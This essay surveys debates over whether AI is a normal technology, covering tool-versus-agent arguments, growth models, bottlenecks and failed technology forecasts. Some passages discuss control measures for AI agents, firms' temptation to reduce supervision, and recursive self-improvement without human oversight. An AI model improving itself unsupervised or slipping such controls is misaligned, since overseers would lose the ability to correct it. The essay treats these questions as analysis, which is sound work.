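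Narayanan and Kapoor think this can work partly because they compare AI with people who also have AI, and they don't expect AI alone to be much more capable than such people in most areas. They admit that chess is an exception, since a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but they think few real jobs reward very fast calculation as chess does. Where a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

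They also think there are many more ways to control an AI system than people usually discuss. Having a person approve every action wastes most of the benefit, and the person soon becomes a rubber stamp. Engineers in other fields have long used less tiring methods:

- An auditor can test a system before anyone relies on it and again at intervals.
- A circuit breaker can halt it automatically when something crosses a safety limit.
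- Under the rule of "least privilege", familiar from computer security, a system gets access only to what its job requires.
- Designers can make its actions reversible.

The law firm might let its agent post corrections that a bookkeeper can undo, for example, and give it no way to make payments.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want control over AI, because AI that makes expensive mistakes is a poor investment. In self-driving cars, the cautious company, Waymo, did best. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. But they admit that social media didn't follow this pattern. Harm from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to trace than a car crash, and competition pushed companies towards more aggressive feeds. They also leave out military AI. These are large exceptions, since armed forces have strong reasons to hand decisions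 to AI quickly, and many uses of AI will have effects as hard to trace as those of a news feed.

If they are right about control, people will spend a growing share of their work supervising AI and telling it precisely what to do. They point out that something similar has already happened in factories, where people who would once have worked by hand now program robots, watch assembly lines and deal with breakdowns.

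When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool, they mean that people decide what it may do and can stop it. A person does not have to operate it step by step, so an agent can be a tool even when a worker delegates a job to it. Their view is compatible with agents taking on much longer jobs, but it would be hard to defend if people could no longer limit or stop those agents, or if competition made them stop trying.

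### What the view predicts about capabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, but they also think its capabilities are "likely to increase indefinitely". They describe a future with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they do not claim to know what comes after it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

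When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some of its users, new readers turned to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In September 2025, the pair called this "strange" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They said more firmly than before that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view.

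So they largely accept the idea that what machines can do will keep expanding for a long time. They have some doubts about how quickly that will happen, and are more confident in their forecast of how quickly the economy will change. Someone who cites them to show that AI is near its limits has misread them.

Their predictions about elections and persuasion do set a limit, but only on how far AI can beat well-equipped people, and that limit could keep rising. They also reject the idea of a finishing line for AI. People often define artificial general intelligence as a system that can do every economically valuable task, but the list of such tasks keeps changing, because when a machine takes over a task, the task gets cheaper and people move to work that machines don't yet do, some of it new. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this theme in a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, and they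 add in the guide that we might not know someone had built such a system even afterwards.

### Objections and replies

Many readers have objected to the word "normal". By May 2026 the journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, was treating "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the question underlying all the others in the AI debate. In November 2026 the education writer Watters (2026) criticized the phrase "normal technology" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education.

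Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. In the guide, they write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but they feared that readers would not see it as an alternative to treating AI as exceptional. They stress that a normal technology can still have strange and unexpected effects. Most observers did not foresee how many people would turn to chatbots for companionship, or that some would develop the delusions now known as "AI psychosis".

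A more substantial complaint concerns what work will be left for people. When steam engines replaced muscle, people moved into mental work, but the Industrial Revolution offers no obvious example of where they go if machines do a large share of that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify and supervise what machines do. The evidence supports them for now, since even the best agents complete only a small share of accounting tasks without a mistake. But the need for supervision depends partly on those mistakes. If agents made very few, firms would be tempted to check them less, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that handing over ever larger tasks will be an "ever-present temptation". They expect the added risk to deter firms, which may be optimistic where a competitor is willing to take it.

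The blogger Scott Alexander pressed Narayanan and Kapoor on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research even faster. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this process leads to superintelligence within a few years, and he was surprised that their essay barely mentioned it. In the guide, they reply that recursive self-improvement would not remove the obstacles that matter to them. An AI system that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish or a law to change.

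That is a good reply for medicine, but a weaker one for work already done entirely on computers. A capable agent, unlike an electric motor, could do some of the reorganising itself, but it could not make a firm's partners agree to the changes. How much AI shortens the usual delay would then depend on how much of that delay comes from the work of reorganising rather than from disagreement, distrust and law, which we can't determine from the histories of older machines.

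Alexander also disputed their prediction about forecasting. Evolution put no pressure on people to be perfect at predicting elections, he argued, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant trained teams with data and software, not unaided human brains, and that they expect better AI to help those teams too. This makes the prediction more plausible but harder to test. The original version allowed the human side "simple automated tools", and if those tools come to include the AI the team is competing against, it will be hard to say what would count as a win for either side.

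The view as a whole has the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor call their central claim "very weak" and say that many readers find it almost a tautology, because hardly anyone denies that a technology has to be used before it has effects. They still think it is worth stating because believers in superintelligence do not accept what follows from it. But the claim that AI's effects depend on its use is not enough to support the forecast that AI will take decades to spread.

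### How the view has moved

After the guide, the two camps set out where they agreed in a joint statement that November, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). Both sides expected AI's economic impact to be on the scale of the internet's, accepted that nobody had solved alignment, and wanted to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without anyone watching.

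A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and summed up its outlook in four theses, none of which uses the word "normal". They call advanced AI "transformative", expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities, want to reform institutions as well as preserve them, and want society to become better at withstanding harm from AI.

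The quadrant of the title comes from a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI company heads among those who see the potential but overlook the obstacles. They also put some of the industry's fiercest critics there, because those critics concentrate on slowing the technology down. The opposite group sees the obstacles clearly and wants to leave them in place. Suppose AI finds promising drugs much faster. One person predicts that it will soon cure nearly every disease, and another replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply but think discussion should start there, and they ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing.

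In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to achieving AI self-improvement and that it mattered little to their argument. But in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they take it seriously, and they made measuring it the first item on their research agenda. They still doubt the usual forecasts because they see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended tasks, including research, where success is harder to judge. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

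The tone of the advice has also changed. The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy, whereas the 2026 announcement opens by saying that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change". These don't strictly conflict, since a country could control AI with familiar methods and still need to rebuild its courts and drug regulators to benefit from it. But if slow institutions are what limit AI's effects, and reformers manage to speed them up, the effects will arrive sooner than they did with electricity. The forecast that AI will take decades to spread therefore partly assumes that such reform will be slow.

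## The view that agents break the comparison with earlier machines

The forecast that AI will take decades to spread assumes people will do most of the work of fitting it into firms and institutions, as they did with motors and computers. An agent could do some of that work itself, along with jobs that earlier machines only helped people do. Some writers think this means the history of tools does not apply to AI at all. Whether they are right depends on whether people will choose agents over tools, how much human labour agents can replace, and how far AI can speed up the research that improves it.

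### The proposal to build only tools

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, pictured future AI as an agent far more intelligent than people that would reshape the world to suit its goal, so it thought the outcome depended on giving the agent the right goal. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought that switching on such an agent would probably end in disaster even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the plan, and he questioned the assumption that advanced AI had to be an agent.

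Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it. He described a tool and an agent as two programs that both start by calculating which action scores best on some measure. The tool then displays that action with its likely effects, while the agent carries it out. A programmer who can separate the two steps can choose which kind of program to write. IBM's Watson, for instance, answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best guesses for a person to choose from.

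Since nearly all software could run as a tool, Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default too. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theories. That was a fair answer to the institute, but it did not show that developers would stick to tools.

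Karnofsky also described how a tool might gain independence. A tool that needed more data could at first only suggest what to collect, and people would review each suggestion. Once they had seen that a step worked as intended, they could let the system take it without review. He meant this as a cautious procedure for collecting data only, but a company that did the same for enough kinds of steps would end up with an agent.

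### Why agents might win

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents in the market. People would rather be driven to their destination than be given excellent directions. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed, and a fully automated rival will beat it.

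People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where each player works with a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program proposed moves and the human chose among them. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. The human's main job now is to prepare openings before the game.

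Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Medical researchers who check results as they arrive can often stop a trial after treating a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need. An AI system that picks its own examples, decides how long to work on a problem and looks things up when it needs to should likewise get more out of the same data and computing power. Besides, an agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

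This last step is right in principle, provided the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. But it leaves out the work of supervising an agent and repairing what it breaks. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the move to agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

The argument about learning also relies on a very broad definition of action. Gwern counts a neural network's choice of which part of a picture to process as an action, so a chatbot's answer to a question about the capital of France would also count. The examples show that making choices during a calculation helps a system, but this doesn't give a law firm a reason to let the system post entries in the ledger.

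Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. They acquired most of their general knowledge the way one would train a tool, by predicting a fixed body of text without choosing what to read or trying anything out. Gwern notes that GPT-3, though trained this way, was surprisingly good at playing the part of an agent. Language models later improved at programming and mathematics through practice, which is closer to what Gwern had in mind.

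### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered an alternative to the single powerful agent. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each with a limited job. Some would coordinate others, and some would develop new services. Together they could eventually do everything people had imagined a superintelligent agent doing.

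Such a service could be very capable and still perform only one task. A translation system, for example, might draw on more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, because all of that helps with difficult texts. Developers could improve it centrally, using data from all its users, and test each version before release.

Drexler thought people would still want agents that plan and act in the world, and he treated these as one more product that the services could supply. But he doubted that anyone would gain much from an agent that kept rewriting itself.

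He accepted that competition on battlefields and in markets gives people strong reasons to hand over tactical decisions, where speed matters. But he argued that they have much less reason to give up control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, there is less hurry and people can evaluate the advice. A trading firm might let a program place orders all day and still decide for itself which markets to enter.

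Many of Gwern's examples, such as trading, fit Drexler's rule. Chess is a harder case. Players gave up control partly because they chose worse moves than the program. If AI became clearly better than company directors at strategy, directors who ignored its advice would also lose to those who followed it. Directors could still insist on making the final decision, but it would become a formality.

### What companies actually sell

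*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats limited services and more integrated agents as two paths that developers can still take. Services are easier to inspect and steer, and integrated agents may be more autonomous and robust.

The products of 2025 and 2026 have features from all three accounts. In the accounting test, the language model proposes an action and a separate program carries it out. This separation matches the one between Karnofsky's two steps, and a firm could easily have a person approve each action before the program carries it out. But a task can require hundreds of actions, and a bookkeeper who had to approve every one would save little work by using the model. Developers could separate deciding from acting, as Karnofsky said, but he was wrong about the default, at least in programming, where users have moved from asking chatbots for code to handing whole jobs to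 agents, much as Gwern predicted.

Most of these agents still work like Drexler's services. They accept a request, work on it within set limits, return a result and stop. OpenClaw, which can run on a schedule and persists between jobs, is a step towards something more independent. Drexler's account is less accurate about how the products are built. He expected broad abilities to come from combining more specialised systems, but a single language model can now translate, write code and check accounts. Since the same model can power a limited service or an agent, moving from one to the other is easier than he suggested.

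### "Not a tool"

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that the owner of a knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, whereas AI is a knife that can make that decision itself. He also asked whether countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons.

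Agents do choose their own steps, so Harari's knife image is a reasonable warning about responsibility, but it leaves out the people who give an agent its task and its access. Harari also said that AI can learn and change by itself, though three months earlier Karpathy had listed the inability to keep learning among the main shortcomings of agents. And a machine that makes decisions may not change the economy any faster than electricity did, so Harari's point does little to settle how long AI will take to spread.

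Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, made a more economic claim in Washington in October 2025. *NVIDIA at GTC October*, Investing.com's account of his speech, reports it as "AI is not a tool. AI is work." But his example of AI worth paying for was the code editor Cursor, which he said makes highly paid engineers many times more productive, and making people more productive is what a good tool does. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the distinction, because companies spend far more on wages than on software.

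In the same speech Huang contrasted AI with the general-purpose computer. An ordinary data centre stores files and runs all kinds of programs, he said, while an "AI factory" makes only tokens. This is compatible with Karpathy's view that the language model is a new kind of general-purpose computer, because the two are describing different parts of the system. People can use the factory's tokens to write a letter, a program or an instruction to other software.

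### If machines can supply labour

If AI really were work in Huang's sense, the usual arithmetic of economic growth would change. Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, and A is how productively people combine them. The number a measures how strongly output responds to capital.

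Suppose a is 0.35 and the number of workers is fixed. Doubling the capital raises output by about 27% (2^0.35 ≈ 1.27). Doubling it again adds another 27%, so an economy with four times as many machines produces only about 62% more. Similarly, when an office keeps buying computers for the same ten clerks, each additional computer adds less output than the one before.

If machines can also do the clerks' work, the economy can double both capital and labour, which doubles output. The next doubling works just as well. People can invest part of the output in more machines and AI workers, and the returns no longer shrink.

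In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against expecting AI automation to cause explosive growth, which they define as at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the normal rate in rich countries. They find that an economy could grow that fast even without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. Using an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, and the chip prices of the time, they put the cost of an AI system equal to an average American worker at about $15,000. At that price, the economy would need to invest about 20% of its output to grow this fast, a normal share for a Western country.

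That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, the AI worker costs $150,000 and the formula requires the economy to invest everything it produces. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. But chips keep getting cheaper, and an AI system might need less computing than a brain to do the same job.

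Growth could also accelerate because more workers means more researchers, who find better methods and so raise A in the formula. New ideas get harder to find over time. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this with an estimate from American data, and calculate that growth would still speed up if doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by more than about 60%, before counting any new ideas. Something similar may have happened for much of human history, when higher output supported more people and more people had more ideas. That loop weakened once richer families began having fewer children.

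Erdil and Besiroglu concede that history seems to count against their view. Electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers all changed daily life, but income per person in the richest countries kept growing at about 2% a year. They agree that this is a good reason to doubt that any given invention will speed up growth, and they would not expect even cheap nuclear fusion to do so.

They make an exception for AI that can do most jobs because an economy can use its output to build more machines or power stations, but not more people. Earlier technologies made each worker more productive without removing that limit. They therefore think it very unlikely that the historical record alone rules out explosive growth. Taking all the objections together, they judge that if AI can do nearly all the work people do, such growth this century is "about as likely as not", meaning a chance of between a third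 and two thirds.

Today's agents are far from meeting that condition. A report by the research organisation RAND uses a similarly demanding standard when it compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI does tasks at least as well as people and can copy itself. An agent that rarely completes an accounting task without a mistake adds to the bookkeeper's output but can't yet replace the bookkeeper. As long as that is true of most jobs, the economy stays close to the case in which doubling the machines adds 27%. One can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect the next ten years to look like the early decades of electricity.

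### Bottlenecks

Suppose it takes the law firm ten hours to close its books, five to check the entries and five for meetings and approvals. Even an agent that checked the entries instantly would save only five hours, so the firm could close its books at most twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it underlies Gwern's trading example. Gwern uses it to explain why firms will want to remove people from the process, but it also shows that firms gain little until they can.

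The same limit holds for a whole economy if it needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. In practice people can often substitute a little, for example by using more of what has become cheap. The table uses a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu to show how many times larger output could become if machines did unlimited amounts of some tasks and people moved to the rest. Elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

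| Share of tasks left to people | Fixed proportions | Elasticity of 1/3 | Elasticity of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |

Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87, so even the figures in the last column may be conservative. If people had to do only a tenth of today's tasks, the bottleneck would still allow a very large increase.

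Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless consider this their weakest argument for explosive growth. Nobody knows what share of tasks would remain, and machine labour would be limited. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. The increase in output might also take a long time. If output doubles over 35 years, it grows by only 2% a year, compared with about 15% if it doubles in five. So the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe matter even if AI eventually does half of all work.

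People will keep some tasks because the law requires a person or customers want one. Audiences still pay to watch human chess champions, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such preferences cover enough of the economy to prevent explosive growth, or that regulation could hold for long. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial methods at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting the export of machinery, but smugglers took out machines, plans and workers. The comparison is imperfect, since a law that requires a doctor to sign a prescription is much easier to enforce than a ban on carrying plans abroad.

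Supervision may be a more serious bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI systems remain too unreliable to make important decisions, a quarter of tasks might stay with people. They think this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if substituting between tasks were also difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep many of those decisions in any case. If people do, AI will probably add less to growth, unless checking an agent's work takes much less time than doing it.

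Bottlenecks also make the argument difficult to test. Even if machines take over tasks at a steady rate, growth is slow at first, because the remaining human tasks limit output, and fastest near the end, when the last of those tasks are automated. Modest growth in the early years would therefore fit both this model and the view that AI is just another tool.

### AI that helps to invent AI

Bottlenecks in research are especially important, because faster research could help remove the others. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare three kinds of invention. The light bulb made people more productive, but its effect on growth faded once everyone had one. The electric dynamo, as a general-purpose technology, had a longer effect. The microscope made research itself more efficient, so it could keep raising growth for longer still. They find signs that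 generative AI belongs with the dynamo and the microscope, but warn that economies have always taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

AI research is a special case because it could lead to the recursive self-improvement that Scott Alexander raised with Narayanan and Kapoor. Drexler expected this to happen gradually, as services took over more research tasks, and he saw no need for an agent that redesigns itself. He thought people would have to supply the fundamental new ideas for some time, but that AI could greatly speed up building and testing them.

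AI that helps build better AI has a partial precedent, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. People still count the computer as an ordinary general-purpose technology. AI would break the comparison if it made its own progress much faster.

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that the idea of a self-improving program sounded very powerful but had not yet led to many "explosions" in software. He also expected that any system able to improve itself this way would already be powerful enough to be very useful as a tool. His first point is weaker now that agents can do whole programming jobs, since programming is a large part of AI research.

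But if improvements get harder to find each year, AI could do a large share of the research and still only keep progress at its old pace. It would then sustain AI progress roughly as electricity and computers sustained economic growth, without speeding it up.

Drexler thought progress could become much faster than that in the longer run. Basic research into better algorithms and training methods could proceed quickly and safely with relatively little human guidance. Developing products needs much more guidance, because people have to explain what they want and judge the results. If he is right, earlier technologies are a poor guide to how quickly AI's capabilities will grow, although hospitals and law firms would still need time to put them to use.

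## The view that history cannot tell us how far AI will go

Some writers go further than Drexler and distrust every comparison between AI and earlier technologies, including those used to predict slow change. They argue that people pick the comparison that fits what they already believe, and that the famous technologies of the past are a biased sample.

### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini, two Georgetown University researchers, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes about AI's future are largely disputes about how history and technology work, which knowing more about AI can't settle. One of the two camps they describe, the transformationalists, expects AI to match or surpass people at a wide range of tasks and to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think this is inevitable, while weak ones, such as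 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely.

Sceptics doubt that AI can or will live up to these expectations. Weak sceptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth. Strong sceptics think long-range forecasts of technology are meaningless, or at least much less useful than short-range ones. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, estimated AI's effects only for the next ten years.

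Kurzweil has a long-running argument with Theodore Modis, a weak sceptic whose research supplied much of the data for one of Kurzweil's books. Modis thinks technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. In the usual formula for such a curve, the growth rate at any moment is

g = k × (1 − x/L)

Here x is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. A technology that has reached 5% of its ceiling still grows at 95% of its original rate, and ordinary noise in the data can easily hide the difference. Early measurements therefore give little indication of where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but he thinks a new one takes over each time, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks progress as a whole levels off too.

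Both kinds of curve have produced bad forecasts. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, though he called the figure notional. About 92% of people in the United States now use the internet. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

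Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions:

- Can something non-biological be intelligent, and would we recognise it if it were?
- How far ahead does it make sense to forecast, and how much of the past should forecasters use? Kurzweil starts his curve at the Big Bang.
- Will new ideas arrive faster than the obstacles to further progress, at about the same rate, or more slowly? One estimate they cite is that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, which counts against the fastest scenario.

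Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have a heavy burden of proof. To expect transformative AI soon, someone has to argue that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the patterns of the past will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. A strong transformationalist has to be certain of all this, which they think is closer to faith than to science. They accept that the weaker version could be defended.

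Some forecasts assume much less than this. A law firm can give its December check to an agent without deciding whether the agent is really intelligent, and AI could take over most office work through decades of steady progress, without exponential growth. Anyone who expects AI to level off soon also needs a reason to expect a limit at that point. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that sceptics, too, rely on subjective beliefs about history.

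### A list of winners

Suppose forty new technologies look equally promising after twenty years, and four of them go on to transform the economy. A historian who studies only those four will find that every one kept growing for decades. But someone choosing among the forty at the time had only a one in ten chance of picking one of the four.

Lists of general-purpose technologies are biased towards successes, because economists usually add a technology after it has succeeded. Continued improvement is also part of the definition, so the technologies on the list are bound to have kept improving. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, defend the category but write that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990. Hydrogen fuel cells, another of their examples, had many of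 the right characteristics but had not become a general-purpose technology, because nobody had made them efficient enough for wide use.

Economists have little to offer on how to spot general-purpose technologies early. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write that economic models give little insight into when the next big idea will come along, though such models help explain which firms adopt a general-purpose technology once someone has identified it. Korzinov and Savin (2016), in *Pervasive Enough?*, found that researchers had largely neglected how these technologies emerge.

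This objection seriously weakens the argument that AI will keep expanding because computers did. It is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to spread, because if AI does turn out to be as important as electricity, earlier technologies that succeeded are the right cases for estimating how long it will take to spread.

### Forecasts that failed

Nuclear power is one of the disappointments. In 1955 the world had two power reactors, with a total capacity of 7.4 megawatts. By 1975 it had about 200, with a total capacity of about 92,000 megawatts (92 gigawatts). Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, forecast 3,600 gigawatts by 2000, with a maximum of 5,300.

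Their main forecast required capacity to grow by only about 16% a year, compared with about 29% over the previous decade. It was still roughly ten times too high, since world capacity in the late 1990s was 343 gigawatts, according to edie's *Nuclear power no longer competitive*. A later forecast from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, cut the figure for 2000 to between 1,030 and 1,650 gigawatts, which was still at least three times too high. Capacity has grown little since. World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* gives 377 gigawatts for the end of 2024, and even the agency's high projection for 2050 is 992.

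Supersonic airliners did worse. According to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*, 14 Concordes entered service. Forecasters at a 1967 airline industry conference had predicted a market for 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978, FlightGlobal reports. Supersonic travel seemed the natural next step because aircraft had been getting faster for decades.

Both technologies stalled even though they worked. Reactors produced electricity and Concorde crossed the Atlantic, but supersonic airliners were noisy and expensive to run, and nuclear power ran into problems that Goodman and Krymm had already listed, including finance, licensing and public attitudes. These cases show that a technology can work and still not spread, which is a risk for AI too, but they provide little evidence about how capable AI will become.

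Technologies do reach limits. *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (Ruttan, 2008) describes how coal-fired power stations reached one around 1960, when boilers could not withstand higher temperatures and pressures. Aircraft with piston engines and propellers had matured by 1935, but engineers then developed the jet engine and aircraft got much faster. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the limits of propellers would still have underestimated how fast aircraft could fly. Forecasts of AI's limits could be wrong for the same reason if researchers replaced today's language models with something better.

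Forecasters have also been far too cautious. In 1980, the consulting firm McKinsey projected that the United States might have 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000, Shaywitz recounts in *Learning From History How to Think About the Technology of the Moment*. The actual number was over 119 million. So past disappointments are no reason to assume that AI will disappoint.

### The dispute over general-purpose technologies

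The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the whole category may hide more than it explains. Bekar and colleagues quote and answer his main objections.

Field points out that a single-purpose machine such as the cotton gin can have enormous economic effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly any effect. The term "general-purpose" therefore doesn't identify the important inventions. He also doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to support general lessons. He argues that the steam turbine made commercial electric power possible, and that economists get the history wrong by focusing on the dynamo.

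Bekar and colleagues reply with a stricter definition, which requires a general-purpose technology to have six characteristics, including a wide range of applications, a crude beginning and no close substitutes. The felt-tipped pen does not qualify because people can use other pens. They accept that the boundary between general-purpose and other technologies is blurred, but argue that economists still find it useful to distinguish a monopoly from a market with a few large firms, although that boundary is blurred too. They also agree that the dynamo was only one part of a system that engineers developed over many decades.

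This is a reasonable defence of the category for economists who build theories of growth, but it makes the category less useful for forecasting. Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave economic effects out of their definition. They count lasers as a general-purpose technology, although lasers fitted into the existing economy without great upheaval. They also say that newer theories don't require productivity to slow down or surge when such a technology arrives. On their account, someone could prove that AI is a general-purpose technology and still not know what it will do to growth.

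The history of electricity gives some support to this caution. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the use of electricity by manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century, and does not find the general boost to productivity that many theories predict.

Economists also disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Some include only steam, electricity and perhaps computing, while Bekar and colleagues add the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. Ruttan includes nuclear power. Anyone counting how often these technologies keep expanding will therefore get a different answer from each list.

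### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection, that progress in AI may not lead where people think it does. In the 1960s, researchers regarded programs that could prove simple theorems and play board games as early steps towards human-level intelligence. Dreyfus answered that by this standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the Moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy.

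He was largely right about the programs of his time. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes how methods that looked impressive on small laboratory problems failed on practical ones. Computers eventually mastered chess, but with techniques that had little other use.

Dreyfus also thought that some tasks were beyond any computer that followed explicit rules. His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* included translating everyday language and recognising varied or distorted patterns among these tasks. He also doubted that computers could play top-level chess, because he believed strong players see what matters on the board as a whole, while a program has to work through the possible moves.

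Computers now do all of these things. They beat the best chess players largely by searching through moves, a method Dreyfus had underestimated. Translation and image recognition improved greatly when researchers switched from hand-written rules to neural networks. Dreyfus was right that the rule-based approach had serious limits, but computers got past them with other methods.

His objection still applies to language models. Their success at programming doesn't prove that the same methods will produce a good manager or scientist. But failures can be just as misleading. The essay in Communications of the ACM also describes six versions of a famous probability puzzle, each with a word or two changed. ChatGPT gave the wrong advice every time, and its tester concluded that it was "just faking it". That was a fair criticism of the model he tested, but no basis for predicting what later models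 could do.

### The same technology as an aeroplane

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses a comparison much like Dreyfus's tree. He likens the AI research that began in 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. In this analogy, today's AI is like the aeroplanes of 1910, which were crude and dangerous but went on to transform war, trade and travel.

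So far this resembles Karpathy's comparison with the computers of the 1960s, since both men expect decades of improvement and enormous effects. But Brooks compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Better aeroplanes will never get there, because the journey needs rockets, which work on different principles. He adds that nobody knows how hard the journey to human-level intelligence is. On a planet twice as wide as the Earth, with the same density, today's chemical rockets probably couldn't even reach orbit.

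The two comparisons start from similar facts but give very different answers about how far today's methods can go. Karpathy's comparison with a general machine suggests no obvious limit. Brooks's has a limit built in, because wings need air and so can't reach the Moon. But Brooks doesn't name anything that human-level intelligence requires and today's methods can't supply, which he would need to do for the analogy to support his forecast. A reader of his blog also objected that the way to the Moon is only empty space, whereas many useful abilities lie between today's AI and a human mind.

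Brooks admits with unusual honesty that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works". The comparison is therefore a good way to explain his view, but it adds almost no evidence for it.

### Deciding without a forecast

People have to make decisions that depend on the future, so refusing to forecast may not be safer, even if comparisons are this easy to distort. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. As Shaywitz reports, the economist James Bessen found in 2022 that no radiology jobs had been lost to AI and that there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists.

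If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would have made that shortage worse. But hospitals that kept training the same number of radiologists were also relying on a forecast. They assumed that demand would stay about the same, which was a better forecast in this case. Governments that plan power stations and students who choose a career can't avoid forecasting either.

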